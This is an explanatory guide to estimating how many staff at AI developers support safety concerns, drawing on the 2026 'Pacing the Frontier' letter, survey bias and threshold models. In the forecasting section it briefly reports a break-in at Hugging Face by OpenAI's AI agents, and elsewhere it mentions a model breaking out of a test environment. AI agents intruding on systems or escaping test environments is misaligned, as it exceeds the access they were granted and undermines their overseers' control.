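# How to estimate employee support for safety concerns at AI developers from petitions, surveys and informal signals

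## What employee support means and what evidence there is of it

Employee support for a safety concern is the share of a company's staff who agree with a stated worry about its products, or with a stated remedy. Journalists, officials and campaigners often want to know that share at AI developers, the companies that build large AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude. They cannot observe it directly, so they infer what other employees think from those who sign open letters, answer surveys, resign, testify or talk to reporters.

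A July 2026 letter shows how widely such inferences can differ. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of several developers asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing, or "pacing", the automated development of AI. On the first day 1,134 people signed, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The newsletter thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reprinted a tally that the AI researcher Andrew Trask made the same evening. He counted 1,095 signers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, calculated that they made up 4% of the three companies' employees.

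Neither a count of more than 1,100 signers nor a signing rate of 4% measures agreement, though the first may suggest broad support and the second very little. The count has no denominator, so the signers could be a large minority of a small industry or a tiny minority of a large one. The percentage has a denominator, but it doesn't separate non-signers who disagreed from those who agreed but kept quiet or never saw the letter. The signature page doesn't help to distinguish these groups, or show whether everyone who signed was convinced.

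### Four things that people call support

Employee support is hard to estimate partly because "support" can mean at least four things: that an employee believes a risk is serious, backs a particular request, is willing to say so publicly, or is willing to make sacrifices for it. Observers often treat these as the same, although the July letter alone has examples of each being true of an employee when another was not.

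Employees can back the same letter while holding different beliefs. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also signed, but said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, only that somebody should have a plan for one. Their colleague Micah Carroll could imagine urgently wanting an indefinite ban on AI development, while another OpenAI signer, who posts as viemccoy, is against stopping at all. Each counts as one signature in the total. Thezvi thinks the drafters made this possible on purpose, by asking only for preparation and leaving the nature of the danger vague. Employees may also refuse to sign because they think a letter is too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, welcomed the letter but complained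 that it understated the danger. He does not work for a developer, but an employee who shared his view might well have refused to sign, and would then look like a sceptic.

Reporters also went beyond what employees had signed. Hadas Gold of CNN began her story by saying that staffers had urged the government to slow AI development, a stronger request than the one they signed. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many signers and told Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta...*, that "they don't want a pause". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* inferred from the signatures a "chilling consensus" among "America's AI architects", a group that has no fixed membership and whose opinions are mostly unknown.

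People may also back a request but not want to say so under their own names. In the copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 entries are anonymous. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter on the right to warn about AI risks, and six withheld their names, The Hill reported. The signers wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns". If so, more people had concerns than felt free to voice them, but nobody could tell from 13 signatures how many more.

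An action is stronger evidence of support when employees give something up to take it. Jacob Coxon of Anthropic appears on the July list, but so does his chief executive, and Anthropic itself endorsed the letter, so signing did not put him at odds with anyone above him. About two months later, in September 2026, he resigned. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested and warned that AI could kill all humans. His resignation is much stronger evidence than his signature of how strongly he held his view.

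The reported level of support can depend heavily on which of the four meanings is used. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees (the numbers are invented), of whom 600 think the risk is serious, 400 back a certain request, 150 would sign it and 10 would quit over the risk. A reporter could write that 60%, 40%, 15% or 1% of the staff "support the safety concern" and have a basis for each figure. The smaller groups are not always subsets of the larger ones, since someone can quit over a risk and still think the proposed remedy useless.

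### A working vocabulary

A petition in a block of flats can illustrate most of the terms that an estimate needs. The example and its numbers are invented. The building's lift keeps breaking down, and a tenant pins up a sheet that reads "The landlord should replace the lift this year."

That sentence is the *position*, the exact wording of the claim or request at issue. "The lift is unsafe" would be another position. The *workforce* is the group of employees the estimate covers, and its size is the denominator. In the block, the 100 adult tenants correspond to the workforce, and adding the absentee owners would change the percentages. *Latent support* is the share of the workforce that privately agrees with the position, whether or not they have said so. Suppose 60 of the 100 tenants agree.

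*Reach* is the share of the workforce that saw the petition or survey and had a real chance to respond. If the sheet hangs in the hall for a weekend and 50 of the 100 tenants see it, reach is 50%. Of these 50, 30 agree and 20 do not. The *signing rate* is the share of reached people who sign, and it is needed separately for those who agree and those who do not. If 15 of the 30 who agree sign, their signing rate is 50%. If one of the 20 who disagree signs to please a neighbour, their rate is 5%. The sheet then has 16 names, or 16% of all tenants, although 60% of the building agrees.

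The obliging neighbour is engaging in *preference falsification*, which means publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view because of expected rewards or penalties. This can hide support as easily as inflate it. For example, a tenant who fears the landlord may claim to like the stairs. When many people hide their views, the result can be *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most members of a group misjudge what most of the others privately think. For example, when nobody follows a lecture, each student may see no raised hands and conclude that everyone else understands.

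A *costly signal* is an act that is evidence of a person's view because it carries a loss or risk that people without the view would rarely accept. A used-car dealer who offers a three-year guarantee is more believable than one who only praises the car, because the guarantee would ruin a dealer who sold bad cars. *Non-response bias* is the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't, as when the guests who answer a hotel's survey are mainly the delighted and the furious.

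*Bounds* are the lowest and highest values of latent support consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. Suppose 20 children in a class of 30 vote for a trip to the zoo, four vote against it and six are away. If the votes are sincere, between 20 and 26 of the children (67% to 87%) support the trip. Narrowing that range requires asking the absent children or assuming something about their views.

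### Why more signatures do not settle the matter

Random error is the difference that arises by chance between a sample and the group it is drawn from. For a simple random sample, its typical size is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of answers, so four times as many answers halve it. Bias is error that consistently pushes in one direction, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

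If half of a large workforce agrees with a position, and 20% of those who agree answer a survey about it but only 10% of those who disagree do, supporters will give two answers for every one from an opponent. The survey will then show about 67% agreement. The usual 95% margin of error around that figure is about 9 percentage points with 100 answers and about 3 with 1,000, so the larger sample makes the result look more reliable without correcting the error.

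Petitions are an extreme case because their signers aren't randomly selected. By the time thezvi wrote about *Pacing the Frontier*, a day after its publication, the number of signers had grown from 1,134 to 1,224. The additional 90 names put more people on the record, but they don't help an observer determine whether signers resemble their colleagues, which is the source of nearly all the uncertainty.

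### The kinds of evidence

Petitions are public and easy to count, while surveys can reach people who would never sign anything. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, a group that only partly overlaps with the developers' staff. Other evidence comes from individuals, such as William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, who testified about AI risk to a US Senate subcommittee in 2024. Donations can be evidence for or against support for a safety position. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was an early funder of Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation of AI. Wildeford's conversations with signers are also evidence, but they are an informal poll with no fixed question and no published tally.

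| Kind of evidence | Date | Instance | What it directly records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition | July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | That each signer put a name, or an anonymous entry, to one text |
| Survey | Late 2023 | Grace and colleagues' questionnaire | The answers of those who replied, to the questions as worded |
| Resignation | September 2026 | Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic | One departure, and the reason he gave for it |
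| Testimony | September 2024 | William Saunders before a Senate subcommittee | One witness's account of his views and experience |
| Donation | August 2025 | Greg Brockman's backing of Leading the Future | A donor and a recipient, and usually a sum |
| Informal poll | July 2026 | Peter Wildeford's talks with signers | One listener's summary of what some signers told him |

None of the entries in the last column is a share of a workforce. Estimating latent support from any of them requires further assumptions, which differ considerably from row to row.

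### Who uses the estimates

Legislators are the most obvious users, since the July signers addressed the US government. In a comment on thezvi's post, a reader who sometimes speaks to policymakers said such letters are useful to them because officials know they lack expertise, and a credible public signal gives them cover to act. A legislator weighing a bill needs to know how much employees support measures like it, and a general figure for worried staff is a poor substitute.

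Managers, by contrast, probably most need to know how many employees would refuse work or leave, and a petition that the company itself endorses is weak evidence of that. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape the petition's language, so its leaders knew something of the mood among employees before the names appeared.

Campaigners look for broad support. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that staff of bitter rivals had reached "strong consensus on this point". The signers agree almost by definition, so anyone estimating support would have to establish whether the staff who did not sign agree too.

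Employees estimate their colleagues' support when they decide whether to speak. Staff of Google and OpenAI who signed an earlier letter, on military uses of AI, wrote that pressure on their companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI*). John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing in July. He wanted to help establish "common knowledge", which means that everyone knows a thing and knows that the others know it. An employee who underestimates how many colleagues agree with her may stay silent needlessly, and her silence then leads others to underestimate agreement too.

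Finally, forecasters turn employee statements into probabilities, and one did so publicly within a day or so of the letter. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. His team had published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at everything, until 2040. In a supplement, he gave his own probabilities for five possible courses of events. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes all five. Under Plan D, the default, companies race as fast as they can. Plan C gives up a few months of the American lead for safety, and Plan B adds efforts to hold China back. Plan A is a verified US–Chinese agreement to slow down, and Plan S shuts development down.

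After the letter appeared, Kokotajlo posted revised figures. In remarks that thezvi reprinted, he said he had changed them "largely in response to today's news", along with other evidence from about the previous two months. He added that they were only guesses. On a Lawfare podcast recorded on 3 August, the host, Kevin Frazier, read out two of the changes, a rise in Plan A from 15% to 18% and a fall in Plan D from 30% to 20%. Frazier linked them to the break-in at the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. But OpenAI had disclosed that incident a week before the letter, so it fits better under Kokotajlo's other evidence than under the day's news. Kokotajlo called the petition "very encouraging" in the same interview.

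The revision is modest. Both Kokotajlo's old figure and his new one fall within the 5% to 20% that his team as a whole gave Plan A or something like it, though his co-authors' individual guesses differed somewhat from his. His estimate is also a forecast of what governments and companies will do, which depends on much besides staff opinion. In the interview he mentioned the thousand signers and the endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic together, so it is unclear how much of the revision came from the number of signatures and how much from the companies' approval. Thezvi suspects that the letter both reveals existing opinion and changes what happens next. Only the part of Kokotajlo's update that came from what the letter revealed is evidence of what staff think, and he did not publish that part separately.

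## Choosing the position and counting the workforce

Latent support is the share of a group that agrees with a claim, so estimating it requires a fixed group and a fixed claim. It is best to settle both before looking at the number of signatures, because choosing either afterwards can make almost any number look large or small. *Pacing the Frontier* leaves a lot of room for choice on both.

### What the signers asked for

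The statement has two short paragraphs of reasons and one request. The signers ask "that the U.S. government support an international effort" to produce the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that leads to better AI systems.

Their reasons are that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and no tools exist for slowing down together. Society therefore "may need the option to buy time".

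The signers want the tools to exist and say only that people may need to use them, so an employee who signed this text did not ask anyone to slow down now. The signers don't specify a date or level of capability at which pacing would begin, who would decide, or what kind of agreement would bind the companies.

Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, changed the request, and so did Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). Le360 correctly reported that the signers wanted no immediate pause, but it also listed a recommendation that is not in the statement, government support for AI safety research. Anyone who takes the position from a news story may estimate support for something that nobody signed, so the wording should come from the original statement.

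### How far the signers' views spread

The copy of *Pacing the Frontier* that akrolsmir posted on the first day includes public comments from 70 of the 1,134 signers. Several of these commenters wanted little more than the option to slow down. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet, but calls it a "no-brainer" to be able to slow down. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, expects deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because he thinks a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, describes pacing as "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that may never be necessary.

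Other signers already want a slowdown. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, fears every path he can see that doesn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, sees "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Micah Carroll raised the possibility of an indefinite ban but argues only for having the choice ready.

The commenters also disagree about more than speed. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now, whereas John Schulman would like the companies to start designing mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gives "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he distrusts what governments might do with such powerful technology. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines thinks many slowdown proposals would put control of AI into a few hands, and he signed in the hope of a better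 design. The commenters also disagree about what "slowdown" means. For Grace Atwood of Anthropic, it means moving more of the industry's effort into safety research, not lowering the pace of research and development.

Sawyer and Schulman each explain why they back the request itself, though they disagree with many of their fellow signers about what should happen next. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* therefore goes a little too far when it concludes from comments like these that signing does not mean agreement.

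The comments show the range of opinion among signers but not how common each opinion is, because only about 6% of signers chose to write one. People with strong fears have a reason to comment, and so do people with reservations who don't want others to misread their signature. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the percentage of comments that favour a slowdown to all 1,134 signers.

### The dispute over the wording

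Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, thinks the letter's mild wording was both deliberate and right. The drafters asked only for preparation, left the danger vague, and wrote of "pacing" rather than using older terms such as pause, slowdown and shutdown. Mowshowitz places the letter on the "Pareto frontier" between explicitness and support, meaning the drafters could not have made it more explicit without losing signers.

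Nate Soares thinks the text understates the danger. It opens by saying that a better future is possible but not guaranteed, and he compares this to a joint statement by engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse, but begin by praising the better commutes it could bring. He also dislikes the phrase "to realize AI's potential", because he thinks AI also has the potential to kill everyone. He approves of the sentence about capabilities outrunning control and of the plain request for help, but he would have written that society may need the option to *stop* before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz also prefers that version, but thinks the word "stop" would have driven away many signers.

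Nobody has tested this, because no version with the word "stop" circulated among the same employees. Still, the comments make it plausible, because Song and Sawyer had serious doubts even about pacing, and viemccoy, who signed, opposes stopping.

Soares's criticism of the phrase "emerging risks" bears more directly on counting support. He suspects that readers will think of current problems, such as a model breaking out of a test environment, while signers may mean machines that displace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous and believes the drafters intended this. Both meanings turn up among the signers. Michael Tontchev of Meta compares controlling a superintelligence to playing chess against it: "You will just lose." An anonymous Meta employee thinks people have exaggerated the security capabilities of the best models but fears attacks on hospitals and schools.

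The two men largely agree that mild wording attracts people who would refuse to sign a stronger text. The more of these people the wording attracted, the less an estimator can infer from a signature about how worried the signer is. Whether the drafters should have been blunter is a political question that the estimator doesn't have to answer.

### A signature supports the weakest reading

Each signature should count only as support for the weakest reading of the text, because an employee who holds only that view would sign, and so would one who wants much more. For this letter, the weakest reading is roughly that the US government should support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development, in case people need them.

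| Position | What a signature alone shows | What individual signers have said |
|---|---|---|
| The US government should support work on pacing tools, in case people need them | Support | Joshua Achiam of OpenAI calls the idea worth serious consideration but is unsure that automated AI research is the right target |
| The current pace is too fast | Nothing | Max Kaufmann of Anthropic thinks so; Jeremy Hadfield does not yet consider it dangerous |
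| Companies should slow down together in the near future | Nothing | David Clyde wants this; Dean Ball does not know whether it will be necessary |
| AI development should stop | Nothing | Micah Carroll can imagine wanting an indefinite ban; viemccoy is against stopping |

Even someone who has studied the wording can easily break this rule. Mowshowitz praises the letter for demanding so little of its signers, but he also writes that it shows "unmistakably" that many employees expect automated research to accelerate soon and are terrified of what might follow. Clyde and Kaufmann do write that they are afraid, and an anonymous signer at Anthropic is terrified by how unprepared society is. But Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, signed while believing that good outcomes are most likely. The evidence of terror comes from the signers' comments, and the other thousand or so signatures don't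 add to it.

An employee could reject even the weakest reading because he thinks any pacing would help China, or because he trusts no government with the tools. The Next Web quotes the economist Christian Catalini asking why China would wait if American companies paced themselves, and some staff presumably agree with him. A signature is evidence that the signer does not find such objections decisive.

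Achiam's comment shows that a few signers may not quite support even the weakest reading. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, also signed but said that "much more clarity" was needed about what pacing would mean. If a signer's comment goes beyond the text, as Clyde's does, it is fair to count that person towards the stronger position too. This gives a minimum count for the stronger position, and the true number may be far higher.

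### Who was able to sign

The workforce in the estimate should match the people who could have signed. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* (2026) reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, and The Decoder reported that they helped organise it. The initiative's website describes the signers as "employees of frontier AI companies", which could cover a few thousand researchers or several hundred thousand people, depending on which companies count and whether all their staff do.

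The list suggests that the organisers were generous about who could sign. On the first day, 533 of the 1,134 signers came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The other 18 came from organisations including Thinking Machines, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that few people would call a frontier company. Wojciech Zaremba signed as an employee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected with OpenAI, and Ben Buchanan signed as a consultant at Anthropic. The signers also include recruiters, sales staff, a lawyer and a content producer.

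Accounts of the list differ on at least one employer. Mowshowitz wrote the day after publication that xAI was conspicuously missing, but a day later Le360 included xAI among the signers' employers. Someone from xAI may have signed in between, or Le360 may have made a mistake.

It is also unclear how strictly the organisers checked identities. Le360 described the 1,273 signers it counted as "verified" but did not explain who had verified them or how. The OpenAI employee known online as roon wrote that he had signed under his real name and that the organisers decided to show his pseudonym, so they evidently handled at least some entries by hand. Outsiders can check a named entry against other public information, but they can see only the employer for an anonymous one. It would take many false entries to change the shares much, and there is no sign that there were many.

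### Trask's percentages

The breakdown that thezvi reprinted shows large differences between the three companies behind Andrew Trask's overall figure of 4%.

| Employer | Signers counted | Staff according to LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

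The numerators are slightly rough. Trask got them by searching the web page for each company's name, which may appear more times than there are signers from that company. One signer gives her employer as "The Anthropic Institute, Anthropic", another gives his as "Google DeepMind, Google", and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI names his company in the first line of his comment. The copy that akrolsmir made on the same day has somewhat fewer signers for each employer, though some of the difference may come from people who signed between the two counts. The choice of count makes little difference to the shares, which with akrolsmir's numbers would be 9.6% for Anthropic, 3.2% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google.

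The denominators are a bigger problem because they come from LinkedIn, where people report their own jobs. The totals omit employees without a profile, which makes the share who signed look too high. They also include people who have left without updating their profiles, contractors who name the client as their employer, and people who falsely claim to work there, which makes the share look too low. Companies that are hiring quickly are harder to count because new staff may take months to update their profiles.

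Nobody outside the companies knows how far these errors cancel out, but we can easily test how much they could matter. Suppose, as an invented example, that Anthropic's true headcount was anywhere from 20% below LinkedIn's figure to 20% above it. The share who signed would then be between 8.2% and 12.3%. The difference is noticeable, but people would describe Anthropic's response in much the same way at either end of that range.

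Comparisons between companies are more reliable than the percentages themselves, because Trask used the same source on the same day for all of them. Anthropic's share is nearly three times OpenAI's. Assuming the Anthropic figure is right, the two shares would be equal only if OpenAI had about 3,600 employees instead of the 10,473 on LinkedIn. An error that large is unlikely, so the difference in signing is probably real, though the two workforces may not differ as much in what they think.

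### The Google mismatch

Trask's figure for Google appears to divide signatories from the whole company by the staff of one division, a mismatch that better LinkedIn data would not fix. The denominator, 10,219, is close to OpenAI's and far too small for all of Google, so it presumably covers only Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. But the numerator includes anyone who signed as a Google employee. One signatory, Toby Scales, is a security executive for media and entertainment at Google Cloud, and others call themselves software engineers without naming a division. Some entries name DeepMind, but most say only "Google".

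The 1.9% figure thus divides signers from across Google by the headcount of DeepMind alone. Calculating DeepMind's share requires removing the signers who work elsewhere in Google, but their number is unknown. If they made up half of the 199 (an invented proportion), the share would fall to about 1%. Calculating Google's share requires the whole company's headcount, which is also missing. If it were 180,000, all 199 signers would amount to about 0.1%. The same signatures can produce figures that differ by a factor of almost 20, and the true share for either group remains uncertain.

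Including Meta also means deciding which part of a social media company counts as an AI developer. Its 62 signers include AI researchers, but also a network engineer and a software engineer at Reality Labs, which makes headsets. Trask left Meta out and so did not have to make this choice.

The 4% total has the same mismatch. It also averages over employers with very different rates, and OpenAI and Google make up almost four-fifths of the denominator. Leaving Google out gives 896 signers among 16,040 staff, or 5.6%. This figure is cleaner, as long as it is presented as the share for two companies and not for the industry. For most purposes, it would be better still to report Anthropic and OpenAI separately.

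### Which employees to count

Even with an exact headcount of Anthropic, we would still have to decide which employees to count as the workforce, and that depends on the question. Research and technical staff may be the only relevant group if we want to know whether the people building the technology are worried. An estimate of how the company's employees as a whole see its products should also include recruiters and the sales team.

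Narrowing the workforce means narrowing the list of signers as well. If *s* is the share of all staff who signed, *q* the proportion of signers who are technical, and *t* the proportion of staff who are technical, then

share of technical staff who signed = *s* × *q* / *t*.

The narrower group has a higher share only if technical people are more common among the signers than among the staff in general.

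The estimate for Anthropic depends heavily on *q* and *t*. There appears to be no public count of its research and technical staff, so both values here are assumptions. If half of the 5,567 employees are technical (about 2,784 people) and 80% of the 546 signers are technical (about 437), then 15.7% of the technical staff signed, compared with 3.9% of everyone else. If only half of the signers were technical, the share would be 9.8% in both groups. Dividing all 546 signers by the 2,784 technical staff gives 19.6%, which would be correct only if no recruiters, lawyers, salespeople or other non-technical staff had signed, and the list shows that some did.

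The list alone isn't enough to determine *q*, because many signers give no job title, and many of those at Anthropic and OpenAI who do give one call themselves "Member of Technical Staff". That title covers both researchers who train models and engineers who maintain apps.

An observer could also divide the workforce by seniority. Mowshowitz remarks that far more than 4% of the "biggest names" signed, and the list includes Anthropic's chief executive and four more of its co-founders, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. But the "biggest names" are not a group of known size. To calculate the share who signed, an observer would need to define the group without reference to the letter, for instance as everyone at or above the rank of vice president on 28 July. If the observer decides who is prominent by looking at the list of signers, the share will be high whatever the rest of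 the senior staff think.

### A checklist

These choices should be on paper before anyone calculates a share. The examples are for an estimate based on *Pacing the Frontier*.

1. Exact wording: copy the request from the original text and write down its weakest reading. Here that is support for developing pacing tools, and not support for using them.
2. Date: take the signatures and the headcount from the same day. The published count rose from 1,134 on 28 July to the 1,324 that the programmer Simon Willison later quoted, so a figure without a date is hard to check.
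3. Eligible employers: name each company, and for a large one name the division. If the list of signers doesn't identify the division, either count the whole company or leave it out.
4. Contractors: include them in both numbers or in neither. Ben Buchanan, the consultant, should count as a signer only if the headcount includes consultants.
5. Former staff: decide whether they belong, and apply the decision to old signatures too. Jacob Coxon was part of Anthropic's workforce when he signed in July, but he should not be in an estimate of its staff in October.
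6. Job group: state whether the estimate covers everyone or only certain roles, and restrict the signers in the same way. If their roles are unknown, use the whole workforce or give the assumed proportions next to the result.

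## Why the number who sign differs from the number who agree

Some employees who agree with a petition don't sign it, and some who sign it aren't convinced. The number of signatures equals the number who agree only if these two groups are the same size, and there is little reason to expect that at AI developers. In November 2023, 747 OpenAI employees signed a letter about who should run the company. Less than seven months later, only 11 current and former employees signed one about the right to warn of AI risks. The letters made different demands, but the risks of signing them were also very different.

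### Why supporters stay silent

The simplest reason employees don't sign a letter is that they haven't heard of it. Employees were passing *Pacing the Frontier* around before its publication, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, so whether someone saw it in time probably depended partly on whom they knew. Thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior staff, and a day after publication he was still urging employees who had not signed to consider signing.

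Other people agree with a letter's main demand but don't sign because they object to a detail. In November 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, agreed with his colleagues' demand that the company's board resign. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he did not sign their letter, mainly because it did not also call for the new board to be independent. Counting only signatures would group him with the staff who wanted the old board to stay.

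An employee may also agree fully with a letter but not sign it because they think signing will achieve nothing. One reader of thezvi's post on the July letter argued that open letters work when staff put pressure on their own managers. The reader compared the July letter to the physicists' letters against nuclear weapons, which had little political influence.

Fear of losing a job is harder to observe, because people who feel it rarely say so. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in 2024, reportedly for leaking. He said in an interview, covered in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, that the real reason was his security warnings to the board and that the company had questioned him about his team's loyalty. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a pattern in which executives lose interest in a safety team, some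 of its members speak out, and the company eliminates the team in a reorganisation. Employees who have seen this happen to colleagues may keep quiet even if no one threatens them.

Foreign employees who lose their jobs can also lose the right to stay in the country. In the US, workers on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled employees, generally have at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change their status or leave. Christian Ryan of Anthropic signed the July letter under his own name and described himself as a foreign national. Nobody knows how many foreign employees chose not to sign because of their visas.

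### OpenAI's exit agreement

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Willison quotes, had seen the document and reported that the promise lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement's existence broke it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (the shares they had already earned), which Piper thought was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

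Leaked documents confirmed that OpenAI had used equity to pressure departing employees, according to Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024). Altman partly acknowledged the problem and said he would fix it, but at first he only invited former employees to contact him privately, according to *OpenAI Exodus*. Later that month, the company said it would release former staff from their promise and leave their vested equity alone.

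Because the secrecy clause hid the agreement from outsiders, an observer before Piper's report could easily have taken former employees' silence as a sign that they had few complaints. Even now, it would be a mistake to use the lack of criticism from people who left before May 2024 as evidence of what they thought.

Ordinary confidentiality terms leave an employee free to say that she is worried but may stop her from explaining why, since the reasons often involve unreleased models or internal tests. Some people would rather say nothing than make a serious accusation they can't support.

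### Why people sign what they only half support

Support from senior management makes signing safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appears near the top of the July list, though we can't infer from this who signed first. A junior employee at Anthropic who saw his name had little reason to fear her managers' reaction, and may have thought they expected her to sign. A request from a colleague at the next desk can also create pressure to sign, because refusing is awkward and signing takes a minute.

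It is unclear whether financial interest raised or lowered the number who signed the July letter. Critics of the letter suspect large AI companies of wanting rules that would keep out new competitors, though The Next Web describes this as an unproven accusation. Employees with shares would benefit from such rules, but a real slowdown might reduce the value of their shares.

The effect on a signer's reputation depends on the audience. Roon of OpenAI drew admiration online when his pseudonym appeared on the list. His colleague viemccoy expected that signing would upset followers who want AI to advance faster, and assured them that he would fight against a permanent pause.

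### Kuran on public and private preferences

The economist Timur Kuran combined these pressures into one framework in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He argues that a person deciding what to say in public weighs three things: the effect on the outcome, such as whether the government adopts a policy; reputation, meaning the rewards and penalties that others will hand out; and the satisfaction of expressing their real opinion or the discomfort of hiding it. In a large group, one person hardly affects the outcome, so the choice depends mostly on whether the wish to be honest outweighs the concern for reputation.

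In an invented example, Anna agrees with a petition and Ben disagrees. Signing would give Anna 3 points of satisfaction from being honest and Ben 2 points of discomfort. If each would also lose 5 points of reputation by signing, neither signs. If their boss and most of their team have signed, and each would gain 4 points of reputation by joining them, both sign. Their signatures show who agrees only when the effect on reputation is between −3 and +2, because in that range Anna signs and Ben doesn't.

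An executive's signature can make a petition's count more or less accurate. If it removes the penalty for signing, employees who agree but had kept quiet can add their names, and the count becomes more accurate. If it also makes refusal look disloyal, employees who don't agree sign too, which can make the count less accurate. The total rises in both cases, so an observer can't tell from the increase alone which has happened.

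Kuran distinguishes preference falsification, which means misrepresenting one's view, from self-censorship, which means keeping quiet about it. An employee who agrees with a letter but doesn't sign it is usually only censoring herself. But when almost everyone has signed, silence looks like opposition, and people who want to avoid that impression have to sign.

His best-known case is the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe in 1989. Many people had hidden their opposition for years, so the governments looked secure until a few protests made it safer for others to join. The collapse surprised even well-informed observers. After the governments fell, some of their former supporters had reason to pretend they had always opposed them. What people said in public therefore exaggerated support for the governments before 1989 and opposition to them afterwards.

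Kuran also argues that hiding opinions eventually changes them, because people learn from the reasons that others give in public. If worried researchers keep their reasons to themselves, their colleagues hear fewer arguments for worrying and may become less concerned. Silence can then reduce latent support as well as visible support.

### Granovetter's thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that participation can change drastically even when individual attitudes hardly change. A person's *threshold* is the number of others who must have joined before she does. It reflects both what she thinks and what she could lose by joining, so a convinced employee who depends on a visa may have a higher threshold than a mildly interested one who could easily find another job.

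Granovetter imagined 100 people on the verge of a riot, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins in, which makes two rioters and brings in the person with a threshold of 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

Now suppose the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The person with a threshold of 0 still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. Participation falls from 100 people to 1, although only one person's threshold has changed and the average has risen from 49.50 to 49.51. Someone who judged the two crowds by their behaviour would think one was full of radicals and the other almost entirely peaceful.

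Let F(x) be the number of people whose threshold is x or less. When x people have joined, F(x) are willing to take part, and the crowd stops growing when F(x) = x. In the original crowd, F(0) = 1, F(1) = 2 and so on up to F(99) = 100. In the altered crowd, F(1) is still 1, so growth stops at one person.

The result does not depend on such a neat sequence. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary, is just under 12.2, about six people join, but if it is slightly larger and the average stays the same, nearly all 100 do.

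A petition may have few signatures because few people agree, or because many agree but too few were willing to sign first. A petition with many signatures may include people who signed only because others had. Such a cascade is difficult to detect from the petition's growth. Signatures that arrive slowly and then quickly could come from people who were waiting for others to sign, but also from people who agreed all along and had only just heard of the petition. Distinguishing the two would require knowing when each signer first saw the petition as well as when they signed.

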